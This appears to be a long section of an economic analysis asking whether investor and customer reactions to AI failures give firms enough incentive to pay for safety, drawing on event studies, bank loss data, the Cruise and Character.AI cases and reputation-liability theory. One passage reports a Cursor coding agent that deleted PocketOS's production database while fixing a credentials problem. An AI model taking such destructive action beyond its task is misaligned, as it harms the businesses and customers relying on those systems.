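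*How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, economists at the consulting firm Brattle, makes the same comparison. When Intel announced delays to its new chips in July 2020, shares in its rival AMD rose. When American regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug in June 2021, shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug, rose too. Investors saw Intel's delays as a gain for AMD, and the approval of Biogen's drug as a sign that Lilly's would also succeed.

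Such reactions distort event studies that compare a firm with its own industry. Suppose an AI failure causes a firm's shares to fall by 5% and lowers its industry index by 2%, because investors now doubt every firm's AI. With b = 1, the expected return is −2% and the abnormal return is −3%, which understates the damage. If rivals gain customers instead and the index rises by 1%, the abnormal return is −6%, which overstates it. The first distortion seems especially likely after AI failures, because distrust of one AI system spreads easily to others. Johannesson and colleagues suggest leaving the affected rivals out of the index, using only the whole market as the benchmark, or looking at price changes within the day.

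Some of the largest recent share price falls connected with AI followed its successes. When Anthropic released a tool for legal work in February 2026, shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell, presumably because investors expected the tool to take business from them. Axios' *The AI scare trade accelerates* (2026) described similar falls that month in industries from trucking to real estate. A study of every sharp fall after AI news would mix these with falls that followed failures, and so greatly exaggerate how much investors punish AI's mistakes.

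### Whether investors price the risk beforehand

Investors could also react before anything goes wrong, by demanding a higher return on shares exposed to AI risk. Finance researchers then call the risk "priced". In theory, investors should demand this only for risks that affect many firms at once. One company's faulty chatbot hardly affects an investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies, so that risk may lower the company's expected profits without earning its shareholders a higher return.

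*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Yanhui Shen, 2026) tested whether AI risks affect stock returns, using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 sorted by type of risk. Only news about misinformation was reliably priced. Shares that tended to rise with such news earned about 0.5% a month more than shares that tended to fall with it, after adjustment for other known factors. But this news peaked mostly because of policy developments, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, and Yanhui Shen interprets the higher returns as compensation for uncertainty about regulation. The study had no separate measure of AI system failures that it could test. *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Kris Shen, 2025) also finds that uncertainty about AI regulation raises expected returns, although the opportunities AI brings lower them.

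In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which they treat as the moment when investors became aware of AI's dangers. They ranked American firms outside the technology sector by ESG score, a rating of how well a company manages environmental, social and governance risks. From the day before the release to ten trading days after, the lowest-rated fifth of firms had abnormal returns of −2.9% and the highest-rated fifth about +1.0%. The gap was wider among firms more exposed to AI and came mainly from scores for social matters such as data privacy. Options that protect against a crash in the low-rated firms' shares became more expensive, while analysts' profit forecasts hardly changed. Ceccarelli and Wang infer that investors wanted more compensation for the risk of a disaster, rather than expecting lower profits.

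The shares of low-rated, AI-exposed firms then outperformed those of high-rated ones by around 55% in 2023 and 2024, which Ceccarelli and Wang regard as consistent with such compensation. Most of the gain must have another cause, such as good news about those particular firms, because it is far too large. In the simplest version of their model, a firm's value is its yearly profit divided by the return that investors require. If they require 8%, a 4% fall in value means that they now require 8% ÷ 0.96 = 8.33%, an extra third of a percentage point a year. Even if the fall had been several times larger among the most exposed firms, the extra return would be a few points a year at most, compared with the actual gain of roughly 25% a year.

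### What banks lose

*AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) measures American banks' losses directly, without relying on investors' opinions. It uses confidential reports to the Federal Reserve from 36 large banking groups, which held about 82% of the industry's assets. Operational losses are those from fraud, errors, lawsuits, system failures and similar events. The paper measures a bank's investment in AI by the share of its American employees with AI skills. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 24% higher quarterly losses, or about $12 million a quarter for the median bank.

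To test whether AI caused the losses, they compared banks that had traditionally hired from universities strong in AI research with banks that had not. Those hiring ties made it easier to recruit AI specialists later, for reasons unrelated to a bank's current troubles. The relationship between AI and losses held. It was stronger at banks with weak risk management, and it came from three types of loss: fraud by outsiders, disputes over products and the treatment of clients, and system failures. AI had no significant relationship with losses from errors in processing transactions, where one might have expected software to reduce human mistakes.

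These figures cover all of a bank's operational losses, so they reflect the errors that AI prevented as well as those it caused. That makes them more useful to a firm deciding whether to automate than a comparison of one error with another. But the study does not identify which losses involved an AI system, and criminals caused many of them. Like the $90 million in the earlier example, these losses are direct costs, and they do not show whether customers or investors thought worse of the bank.

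### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares AI incidents with similar human errors, so they don't show whether investors punish a firm more for an AI agent's mistake than for an employee's. Song and colleagues studied only AI failures, and Durongkadej and colleagues compared five firms that had AI incidents with firms that had none.

Comparing average share-price falls from separate studies would not show whether investors punish AI failures more harshly. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali cite research on 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries, after which the companies' shares fell by an average of 0.76% on the day. If shares fell by the same amount after AI failures, investors might still be harsher on AI, because an explosion usually does far more harm than a chatbot's mistake.

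An incident also reveals that the firm uses AI, and investors may react to that too. Keil, Martin and Schiereck, in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, found an average return of −0.176% over three days after 526 AI announcements by large European firms. Kurter and Bhatti, in *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, found no significant effect for 138 announcements by large British firms. The European loss is small, but it is more than half the average loss in the 776 cyberattacks. As with brand attitude, researchers would have to subtract the reaction to the firm's use of AI to measure the reaction to the mistake.

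A proper test would pair each AI failure with an employee's failure at a similar firm, with similar harm and publicity, and compare the abnormal returns. If returns varied as much as they did after cyberattacks, researchers would need about 100 pairs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 percentage points, which is as large as the fall in the example at the start. Detecting a half-point difference would take about 900. Finding suitable pairs would be difficult because an employee's mistake rarely makes the news unless something else about the case is unusual.

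## What customers do after real AI failures

Investors who sell a firm's shares after an AI failure are guessing how its customers will behave. For a few well-known failures, records of subscriptions, app use and revenue can partly test that guess. But a service can also shrink because a regulator suspends its permit, lawsuits frighten its investors or its owner stops funding it. Customers may never have had to choose in such cases, even though people often cite them as proof that the market punishes careless AI firms.

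### Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against a red light, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped with her pinned underneath, then dragged her 20 feet at about 7 miles an hour. According to the Los Angeles Times (2023), Cruise quickly announced that the car had stopped as it should and that a human driver could not have reacted as fast, but did not mention the dragging.

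The public learned of the dragging on October 24, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. By Cruise's account, one reason was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Smart Cities Dive reported that the department also considered the cars unsafe for public use. Within days Cruise, which at its height also ran taxis in Austin, Houston and Phoenix, paused its driverless service.

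Passengers therefore had 22 days to react to a crash that a human driver seemed to have caused, and only a few days to react to the dragging. After that, ridership was zero because there were no cars to book. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, examined the crash and the company's dealings with regulators and the media, but not bookings. Cruise's booking records for those 22 days could still help show whether passengers punished the company. If they did, bookings should have fallen more in San Francisco, where the crash was local news, than in the other three cities.

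The authorities, by contrast, reacted to the omission as well as to the crash. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Quinn Emanuel found that nobody at Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. Fortune (2024) reported that staff had meant to show regulators the whole video, but the connection failed in some meetings and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Regulators considered a fine of $1.5 million over the alleged cover-up. Cruise also had to pay $500,000 for lying about the dragging, according to 6abc's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024). A penalty for lying is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding.

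General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Some coverage, such as KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*, linked the decision to the crash, but GM cited long development times, high costs and growing competition (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*). It had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, and Panday (2024), in *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*, reported that leaving was expected to save over $1 billion a year. Mathews (2024) noted in Fortune that GM's executives had kept promising for more than a year after the pause that the taxis would soon be back.

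The crash probably contributed to General Motors' decision to stop funding the driverless car service, since a company that has lost its permits falls behind its rivals. But the service was also losing money, and General Motors' complaint about growing competition suggests that other firms still expected people to ride in driverless cars. The case is good evidence that regulators and owners can end an AI service after a failure, but it provides almost no evidence about how passengers respond.

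### Character.AI

Character.AI runs an app on which people chat with invented characters, and many of its users were children. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide at 14 after months of intimate conversations with its chatbots. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, called the lawsuit the first of its kind. Other families sued too, and the company settled several of the cases early in 2026. Customers had two years to leave between Garcia's lawsuit and the company's bankruptcy filing on October 12, 2026.

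The company's accounts complicate the impression that the market was punishing a dangerous product. The table combines figures from the chief executive's sworn declaration to the bankruptcy court, reported in Rijo's (2026) *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, with earlier figures from the statistics site DemandSage and from PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

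| Date | Monthly users | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | | $0.6 million from subscriptions |
| Mid-2024 | 28 million | |
| October 2024 | First lawsuit | |
| December 2024 | | About $1.4 million from subscriptions |
| February 2025 | 20 million | |
| Summer 2025 | | About $2.5 million in total |
| August 2026 | | $5.3 million in total, including $2.8 million from subscriptions |
| October 2026 | 12 million | |

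Two of the revenue figures are calculated. The $1.4 million comes from about 139,000 subscribers paying $9.99 each, and the $2.5 million is an annual rate of $30 million divided by 12.

Paying customers did not desert the company after the lawsuits. Subscription revenue roughly doubled between December 2024 and August 2026, and total revenue peaked two months before the bankruptcy. The declaration attributes part of the rise in subscriptions to marketing, so the lawsuits may still have driven away customers whom the company then paid to replace. No similar app without lawsuits is available for comparison.

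The number of users fell by more than half from its 2024 peak, but the fall has several possible causes. DemandSage attributes it to cheaper and better rival chatbots. The peak also came in the summer of 2024, before the first lawsuit. Appfigures' *How Big is Character AI* (2024) reports that monthly downloads rose from about 1.1 million in the first half of that year to more than 4 million in the summer, when children were out of school, so some decline was likely anyway. The three user counts also come from different sources, which may define a user differently.

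In October 2025 the company also announced that people under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats by November 25, partly in response to regulators, according to Fortune (2025). Any teenagers who left because of this were not punishing the company. Visits to the website still rose from 185.5 million in October 2025 to 194.4 million in January 2026, according to Similarweb figures reproduced by DemandSage. Some teenagers may have got past the age check, and the figures exclude the mobile app.

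Costs explain the bankruptcy better than customers do. In August 2026 the company had revenue of $5.3 million and was losing $8 to $9 million a month, so its costs were about $13.8 million. To break even at those costs, it needed 2.6 times the revenue. If lost customers were the whole explanation, they would have had to take away more than 60% of what the company would otherwise have earned:

1 − 5.3 ÷ 13.8 = 62%.

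Even that is too low, because each extra user would have added to the computing bill. The company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026), or about $7 million a month, which is more than it earned in its best month. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported that the company partly blamed its legal costs but considered the business unsustainable even without them.

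The families' lawsuits seem to have hurt Character.AI mainly by deterring investors, while its users kept paying. Many AI companies lose money and rely on new investment to survive, and Character.AI told the court that lawsuits and regulators had put investors off.

The sale supports this reading. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's December 2 statement, names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, at over $32 million. Disney, which had earlier demanded that the company remove Disney characters, is to pay $20 million to license some of Character.ai's technology and other intellectual property. A court still has to approve both deals, with hearings set for December 7 and 8.

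The price of the platform is about six months' revenue at the August rate. In 2025 a valuation of $1 billion would have been 33 times a year's revenue. But the buyer plans to keep the app running with its existing accounts and chat histories, which suggests it doesn't expect the users to leave. The buyer opened the bidding at $10 million (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*), and the auction more than tripled that. Forty-two state attorneys general objected because they were worried about children's private conversations. By their count, minors hold 2.1 million of the 21 million American accounts. The company says that no under-18 accounts will go to the buyer.

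### A deleted database

Business customers might react more strongly than people who chat for fun, because they can lose their livelihood to a failure. In April 2026 PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a problem with login credentials and, while trying to fix it, deleted the company's database in nine seconds. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes a 30-hour outage in which rental firms lost access to customer records and bookings. PocketOS recovered the data two days later.

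Mallett gives no later sales figures for Cursor or PocketOS, so it is unclear whether either lost customers. The case does show how hard it can be for the people harmed to punish the right firm. A traveller whose booking disappeared had probably never heard of Cursor or PocketOS, and could complain only to the rental firm. Mallett's article treats Cursor and Anthropic as one company, but Anthropic supplied only the model. The rental firm could leave PocketOS, PocketOS could stop using Cursor, and Cursor could switch to another developer's model, but each firm would choose how much of the punishment to pass on.

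PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was angry at Cursor, but he also blamed the whole industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making them safe. "This isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API," he wrote. Longoni and colleagues found the same spread of distrust in the laboratory. It weakens the case for switching, because a customer who thinks that every coding agent might delete a database gains little by moving from one to another.

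A programmer whose AI agent deletes something by mistake can also keep the agent and remove its permission to delete. This may often be sensible. One failure after hundreds of completed tasks should hardly change the programmer's estimate of how often the agent errs, but it does change the estimate of how bad an error can be, and tighter permissions limit the damage. If many customers respond this way, the developer's sales will barely change, even though customers have taken the failure seriously.

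Consumer traffic to Anthropic's chatbot suggests, very roughly, that such an incident may matter little to the general public. According to EMARKETER's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that's causing ChatGPT to lose out*, the flow of ChatGPT users to Claude grew by nearly 50% from April to May 2026, just after the deletion. Most of these people were not buying coding agents, and few are likely to have known which model PocketOS had been using.

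### When a firm brings people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a common example of a firm that went too far with automated customer service. Futurism reported that Klarna had replaced support staff with AI and then had engineers answering the phones as the AI failed.

A reversal like this doesn't prove that customers punished the firm. Managers may have seen cancellations, but they may also have seen longer queues, repeated calls about the same problem, or bad publicity that they expected to drive customers away later. The engineers' new duties hint that customers stayed, at least for a while, because somebody had to answer their calls. The reason for the reversal matters for safety. A firm that brings people back because customers are leaving is responding to punishment, whereas one that does so because unresolved calls cost more than staff is correcting a budgeting mistake and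 would have done so even if no customer had left.

Outsiders also learn of a reversal only when a firm admits it or a journalist finds out. They would not see a company scale back its AI by quietly sending more chats to people or narrowing the questions its agent may answer.

### What people say they will do

Survey results are much harsher. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 American adults. More than half had tried to get around a chatbot, and more than half would give up on an automated system after only three minutes. For complex service requests, 13.6% trusted AI and 30.4% did not trust it at all.

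The poll came from Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service. Parloa benefits from the idea that bad automation drives customers away, as long as its own product is seen as good automation. In the same poll, 85% of respondents said they would probably accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten, which is roughly the kind of product Parloa wants to sell.

The poll relied on what people said about themselves and asked for no evidence of cancelled accounts, so it cannot confirm the article's headline that customers are leaving. Its questions also mixed AI with other annoyances, such as waiting on hold, a familiar complaint about call centres staffed by people. Parloa's own press release led with the finding that one in three Americans would rather switch brands than be put on hold. Asked for their biggest frustration, 25.9% of respondents chose a bot that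 did not understand them and 22.8% chose long hold times. A firm that replaced its bot with too few people might lose nearly as many customers as it would have by keeping the bot.

These results don't show how many customers a firm would lose after an AI error, because the poll did not separate errors by AI from errors by people. In *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations*, Walk-Morris (2026) reported a more relevant survey by SmartCustomer, a consumer review site, in which some shoppers regretted buying what an AI had recommended. More people were turning to AI for such recommendations when the survey appeared, so some shoppers may have regretted one purchase and still asked AI for advice on the next.

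### Growth can hide departures

Use of AI has grown quickly even as people tell pollsters they distrust it. According to Similarweb figures in The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, generative AI websites had 9.5 billion visits a month between June 2025 and May 2026, up 70% on the year before, and app downloads rose 58% to 4.4 billion. In June 2026, Sensor Tower (2026) projected that time spent on AI apps would more than double over the year.

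The growth is not quite steady. Apptopia found that daily use of AI apps in the United States, excluding Microsoft's Copilot, peaked in May 2026 and then fell for three months in a row, to 13.9% below the peak in August. The decline could be a sign of fatigue or distrust, but it coincided with the school holidays, and people can use most assistants in a browser instead of an app.

An AI app can grow quickly even while many of its users leave. The Next Web reported that Meta AI's monthly users in the United States rose 435% in a year, while Apptopia put its churn rate, the share of users who stop using an app over a given period, at 53%. An app with 100 users that loses 53 of them and gains 200 new ones grows to 247. Some of the people who stopped using Meta AI might have left because of a bad answer.

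The growth figures and the complaints also concern different products. People choose to use ChatGPT or Gemini, often for free, and can stop at any time. They use an airline's chatbot because the airline makes them go through it to get a refund. Someone can use an assistant every day and still resent the airline's bot. The 70% growth in visits therefore can't show that customers forgive firms for their service agents' mistakes, and a poll about service agents can't predict what people will do about assistants.

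A person let down by one AI assistant can easily try another, whereas an airline's customers can't switch chatbots without switching airlines. In Sensor Tower data reported by EMARKETER, Claude received 2.1% of the visits people made after leaving ChatGPT's site over six months, and 3.2% in the latest month, though many of these visitors probably use both.

### A field test with real customers

No field study appears to have compared what customers do after an AI agent's mistake with what they do after an employee's. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) simulates the AI market using assumed rules for how customers react to incidents. A large company could replace such assumptions with evidence from records it already has.

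A firm could randomly assign incoming chats to an AI agent or a person and then track the customers for a year. This would measure the total effect of automation on cancellations, which is what the firm most needs to know. It would not show whether customers punish an AI's mistake more than the same mistake by a person, because the two would make different mistakes. A person might misread a form, for example, while the agent might invent a rule, leaving customers with different problems.

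A better comparison would use a mistake that both make for the same reason. Firms often keep their policies in one internal document that staff and software both consult. Suppose the document gives the wrong refund deadline for a month before anyone notices. Every customer who asks about refunds in that month gets the same wrong answer, from an agent or a person, and chance decides which. Customers who ask after the correction get the right answer from the same two sources. The extra damage from a machine's mistake is then

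(share leaving after AI's wrong answer − share leaving after AI's right answer) − (the same difference for people).

The subtraction removes the customers who would have left just because they disliked talking to a bot. The firm would have to keep the records of a mistake it had already made, but it would not have to mislead anyone on purpose. It would also have to tell customers whether they were dealing with a person and compensate both groups in the same way. It could also see how many customers noticed the mistake.

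If between 10% and 15% of customers leave in a normal year, the test would need about 4,000 customers in each of the four groups, or 16,000 altogether, to detect a difference of three percentage points. If one chat in a hundred concerned the refund deadline, reaching that total would take 1.6 million chats. The mobile phone company in Crolic and colleagues' study had about 460,000 chats a year with its bot in one country, so the test would need a very large firm or several wrong rules combined. The firm would also have to be willing to publish the result, which would let both customers and competitors see how often people leave after its AI agent's mistakes.

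## When fear of lost custom is enough to pay for safety

A firm that knew how many customers it lost to its AI agent's errors could compare that loss with the cost of preventing those errors. If the loss were always larger, firms would protect their customers to protect their own income, without being forced to. Economists worked out the conditions for this long before chatbots existed, so most of the argument is theory, illustrated here with invented figures, and almost all the market evidence comes from other industries.

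### How repeat custom keeps a firm careful

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep a firm honest if no court enforced its promises. The firm in their model places no value on honesty. Buyers can judge the quality of its product only after paying, so it could charge the price of a good product, deliver a poor one and keep the difference. But a cheated customer tells all the others, and from then on nobody buys goods from the firm unless they can check the quality first.

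In a simplified version, the firm earns a profit of m a year on each customer and could save a further s a year by being careless. If it is careful, it earns m every year. If it is careless, it earns m + s for one year and then nothing. Care pays when

m ÷ r > s,

where r is the interest rate and m ÷ r is today's value of a yearly profit of m that starts next year. With interest at 5% and a possible saving of $20 per customer, a profit of just over $1 a year is enough.

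The firm must have that profit to lose, though. If competition drives the price down to what the good product costs to make, m is zero and the firm always cheats. Klein and Leffler concluded that buyers have to pay a premium above that cost, which the firm loses if it cheats. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reached a similar result. In his model, sellers can profit by lowering quality until buyers find out. The premium keeps them from doing so and repays honest sellers for what they spent building their reputations.

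The model depends heavily on every customer leaving. Suppose instead that a share x of the customers leave after the first careless year and the rest stay for good. The firm can then go on being careless, and care pays only if

m > s × (1 + r − x) ÷ x.

| Customers who leave | Yearly profit per customer at which care pays (s = $20, r = 5%) |
|---|---|
| All | $1 |
| Half | $22 |
| A fifth | $85 |

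A firm that earns $10 a year from each customer would be careful in the first case and careless in the other two.

### The firm's sum and society's

Few firms plan to cheat their customers. More often, a firm has to decide how much to spend on preventing mistakes that it would prefer not to make. If it spends x on safety, the probability of a failure is p(x), which falls as x rises, and a failure costs the firm L. The firm does best by choosing the x that minimises

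x + p(x) × L.

Society as a whole does best with the x that minimises

x + p(x) × H,

where H is the total harm to everyone. The firm spends the right amount if L equals H, too little if L is smaller and too much if L is larger.

Suppose an airline could buy a $60,000 check of its AI agent's answers that would prevent 1,000 errors, each of which costs a customer $100. The check prevents $100,000 of harm, so it is worth buying. The airline's own loss is different. Refunds cost it $30 per error on average, 40% of the victims notice the error and blame the airline, and each customer who leaves costs it $300 in future profit. Its loss per error is therefore

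$30 + 0.4 × (share of blaming customers who leave) × $300.

| Blaming customers who leave | Airline's loss per error | What the check saves the airline | Does it buy the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $54 | $54,000 | No |
| 35% | $72 | $72,000 | Yes |
| 80% | $126 | $126,000 | Yes |

In the first case, the airline skips a check that would have been worth its cost, which economists call under-deterrence. The break-even point is 25%, and a firm may be able to move its customers across it with a well-worded apology, without preventing any errors.

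Even in the second case the incentive is too weak. The airline buys any safety measure that costs less than $72 per error prevented, so it buys this check at $60 but would turn down one at $90 that was also worth having. According to Wehrly, an economist who studies penalties for polluters, the theory of optimal penalties requires legal and reputational penalties to add up to the total social cost. On that principle, the law would have to add $28 per error in the second case and $46 in the first. In the third, the airline already loses $26 more than the social cost.

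### Errors that nobody notices

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) expect customers to react weakly when losses are small, rare, hard to trace to the product, delayed or concealed. An AI agent's wrong answers often cause small losses that are hard to detect.

Customers are also much more likely to notice some wrong answers than others. Moffatt found out about the chatbot's mistake because it had promised too much and Air Canada then refused to pay. If a chatbot wrongly told a passenger that no refund was available, the passenger would probably never apply, and so never find out.

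Suppose that half of the errors in the example are false promises, which 70% of customers notice and which cost the airline $60 each in refunds. The other half are false refusals, which 10% notice and which cost it nothing. The averages are still 40% and $30. If 35% of the customers who notice leave, the airline loses

false promise: $60 + 0.7 × 0.35 × $300 = $133.50

false refusal: 0.1 × 0.35 × $300 = $10.50.

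The average is still $72, but the airline would now pay up to $133 to prevent a false promise and hardly anything to prevent a false refusal, although each costs the customer $100. It would even have a reason to make the agent more reluctant to promise refunds, which would turn some false promises into false refusals. The calculation leaves out the refunds the airline keeps when the agent wrongly refuses them, which would make false refusals profitable.

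Customers may also notice too late. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a delay. In his model, when sellers set quality once and for all, it ends up below the level that fully informed buyers would get. In the simplified version of Klein and Leffler's model, if all customers leave but take T years to find out, care pays only if

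m > s × ((1 + r)^T − 1).

With the same figures, care pays once yearly profit reaches $1 if customers find out after one year, $3.15 if they find out after three and $12.58 if they find out after ten. Passengers learn about a false refund promise within weeks, but customers of a bank's AI agent could take many years to learn that it had given them poor advice about pensions.

Poor information does not entirely remove a firm's incentive to take care. In *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983), buyers can judge quality only imperfectly even after using the product, but careful firms still end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in new ones.

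Customers who notice an error also have to know which firm to punish. Klein and Leffler assume that they do, and add in a footnote that otherwise the whole industry loses sales, a problem of shared reputation. Customers can easily identify the firm responsible when an airline's own chatbot makes an error, but this was much harder for the travellers in the PocketOS case.

### Customers who cannot leave

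If the airline in the example is the only one that flies where its customers want to go, none of them leave, and it loses only the $30 in refunds. It then buys only measures that cost less than $30 per error prevented, however angry its customers are.

Firms can also make it harder for customers to leave. In the simulated AI market that Dave and colleagues built, developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product. Spending on safety makes incidents less likely, while spending on product raises the cost of switching to a competitor. This is a plausible assumption of the simulation, not a finding. In the example, if the airline got the share of customers who leave after blaming it down from 35% to 20%, perhaps with a loyalty scheme, it would save $18,000 without preventing any errors, and it would stop buying the check.

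Publicity works in the opposite direction. The example includes only customers who experienced the error themselves, whereas in Klein and Leffler's model everyone hears about it. If every two customers who left persuaded a third to leave, each departure would cost the airline $450 instead of $300. With 20% leaving, the loss per error would rise from $54 to $66, and the airline would buy the check after all.

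### When the victims are strangers

Fear of lost custom does least to prevent harm to third parties, who are not the firm's customers and so cannot take their custom elsewhere. They include a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi, or someone whom an AI agent defames to a customer. If the 1,000 victims in the example were third parties, they would have no custom to withdraw. Even if the airline paid them the same $30 on average, the check would save it only $30,000, so it would skip the check.

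The best market evidence on this point comes from pollution. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms that broke environmental laws lost significant market value, but that the loss was about as large as the legal penalties. According to a summary published under the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000. Share values fell by an average of 1.69% when an allegation was first reported. Where penalties were known, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average cost of cleanup or legal compliance was $93.6 million. Legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the firm's value, more than the average fall in its shares.

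When the researchers left out cases that the press first reported at settlement, the reputational part of the loss was about 20% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In Karpoff and Lott's earlier work on fraud, where the victims did business with the firm, over 90% of the penalty was reputational. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the pollution study and got the same result. With more recent data, they found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average.

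The main weakness of the subtraction method is that the pollution studies have to estimate what legal costs investors expected at the time. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, largely avoided this problem by studying British financial regulation between 2001 and 2011. Regulators then kept investigations secret until they had finished, and announced the misconduct and the penalty together. Investors also very rarely sued afterwards. The researchers started with 341 announcements and were left with 40 after removing cases such as those that concerned individuals or unlisted companies, had leaked early or coincided with other news. The table gives averages as a percentage of the firm's market value.

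| | Customers or investors harmed (26 cases) | Third parties harmed (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in value over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0 |
| Change in value after allowing for fine and compensation | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Firms that had harmed customers or investors lost far more than they had to pay, while those that had harmed third parties had no measurable loss, only a small gain that was well within chance. According to the paper's abstract, the reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines. When compensation is added to the fines, the ratio is about five to one (1.41% against 0.27% over all 40 cases).

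The comparison has two weaknesses. It includes only 14 third-party cases, so the average is uncertain by about two percentage points in either direction, and a moderate loss is still possible. The two groups also differed in more than who was harmed. Half of the third-party cases were failures to report transactions properly to the regulator, which might not have worried people much, while the other group included banks and insurers that had sold customers unsuitable mortgage products. Still, pollution does obvious harm, and the studies of polluters reached the same conclusion.

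In a VoxEU column, Armour and his co-authors argued that regulators should therefore impose much larger penalties for third-party wrongs. In this sample, British regulators had instead penalized those wrongs less, with firms that had harmed third parties paying an average of 0.19% of their value, compared with 0.31% for the others.

Some harm to strangers does alarm customers. Someone who reads that a robotaxi failed to detect a pedestrian may reasonably wonder what else it fails to detect, and stop using the service.

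### Firms with little to lose

A firm cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a start-up worth $2 million runs an AI agent that has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of harm. A $100,000 precaution would halve that chance. It would reduce expected harm by 0.5% × $50 million = $250,000, but it would reduce the owners' expected loss by only 0.5% × $2 million = $10,000, so they have no financial reason to buy it. Making the firm liable for the $50 million would not change this, because it could not pay.

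Future profits also matter less to a firm that may soon fail. If the owners expect a one in three chance each year that the firm will fail whatever it does, the interest rate in the first formula effectively rises from 5% to 57.5%, and the yearly profit needed to keep the firm careful rises from $1 to $11.50. Character.AI had no profit to protect, although its owners could still hope for a sale or a future profit. Klein and Leffler also assume that a firm caught cheating cannot start again in the same industry under a new name, but a small software company could do so quite easily.

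Fear of losing customers is a stronger incentive for large, established firms. Polinsky and Shavell argue that firms with high sales have more to lose if customers think their products are dangerous, and that large firms care more about their reputation because they sell many products and plan for longer. Armour and colleagues' regressions suggest that a firm twice as large loses about 0.3 percentage points less of its value, though that would still be more money. An airline therefore has stronger reasons to prevent its chatbot's errors than the start-up that may have built it.

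### The dispute over product liability

Polinsky and Shavell took the argument about market forces further than most economists. They concluded that product liability, manufacturers' legal responsibility for harm their products do to customers, probably costs more than it is worth for many widely sold products. For every dollar that victims receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Market forces and safety regulation already push firms to be careful, they argued, so the law should get credit only for the safety it adds. Studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine had found no measurable improvement in safety from liability. They noted that the same method could be applied to services.

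They cite cases in which sales collapsed as evidence for market forces. After seven people died from contaminated Tylenol capsules in 1982, the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996 after bacteria in its products killed one person and made about sixty ill. Audi's American sales dropped by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated without warning. Customers also reward safety, for example by paying more for a Volvo.

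These cases show that customers can punish a firm severely, but they are weaker evidence that customers punish carelessness. Somebody had tampered with the Tylenol capsules, and a government study blamed drivers for Audi's sudden acceleration. If sales collapse when a firm is not at fault, spending more on safety may not prevent the collapse. Tylenol recovered to 24% of the market before the end of 1982, with tamper-resistant packaging and many coupons. All three cases also involved a fear of death or injury, which a wrong answer about a refund does not cause.

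Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that a handful of anecdotes could not justify abolishing a body of law. They noted that buyers take time to learn of a danger. Defective Firestone tyres, for example, probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Lawsuits also produce much of the news that customers react to, so market forces might weaken if the lawsuits stopped. Polinsky and Shavell had acknowledged this effect but, according to Goldberg and Zipursky, had not weighed it.

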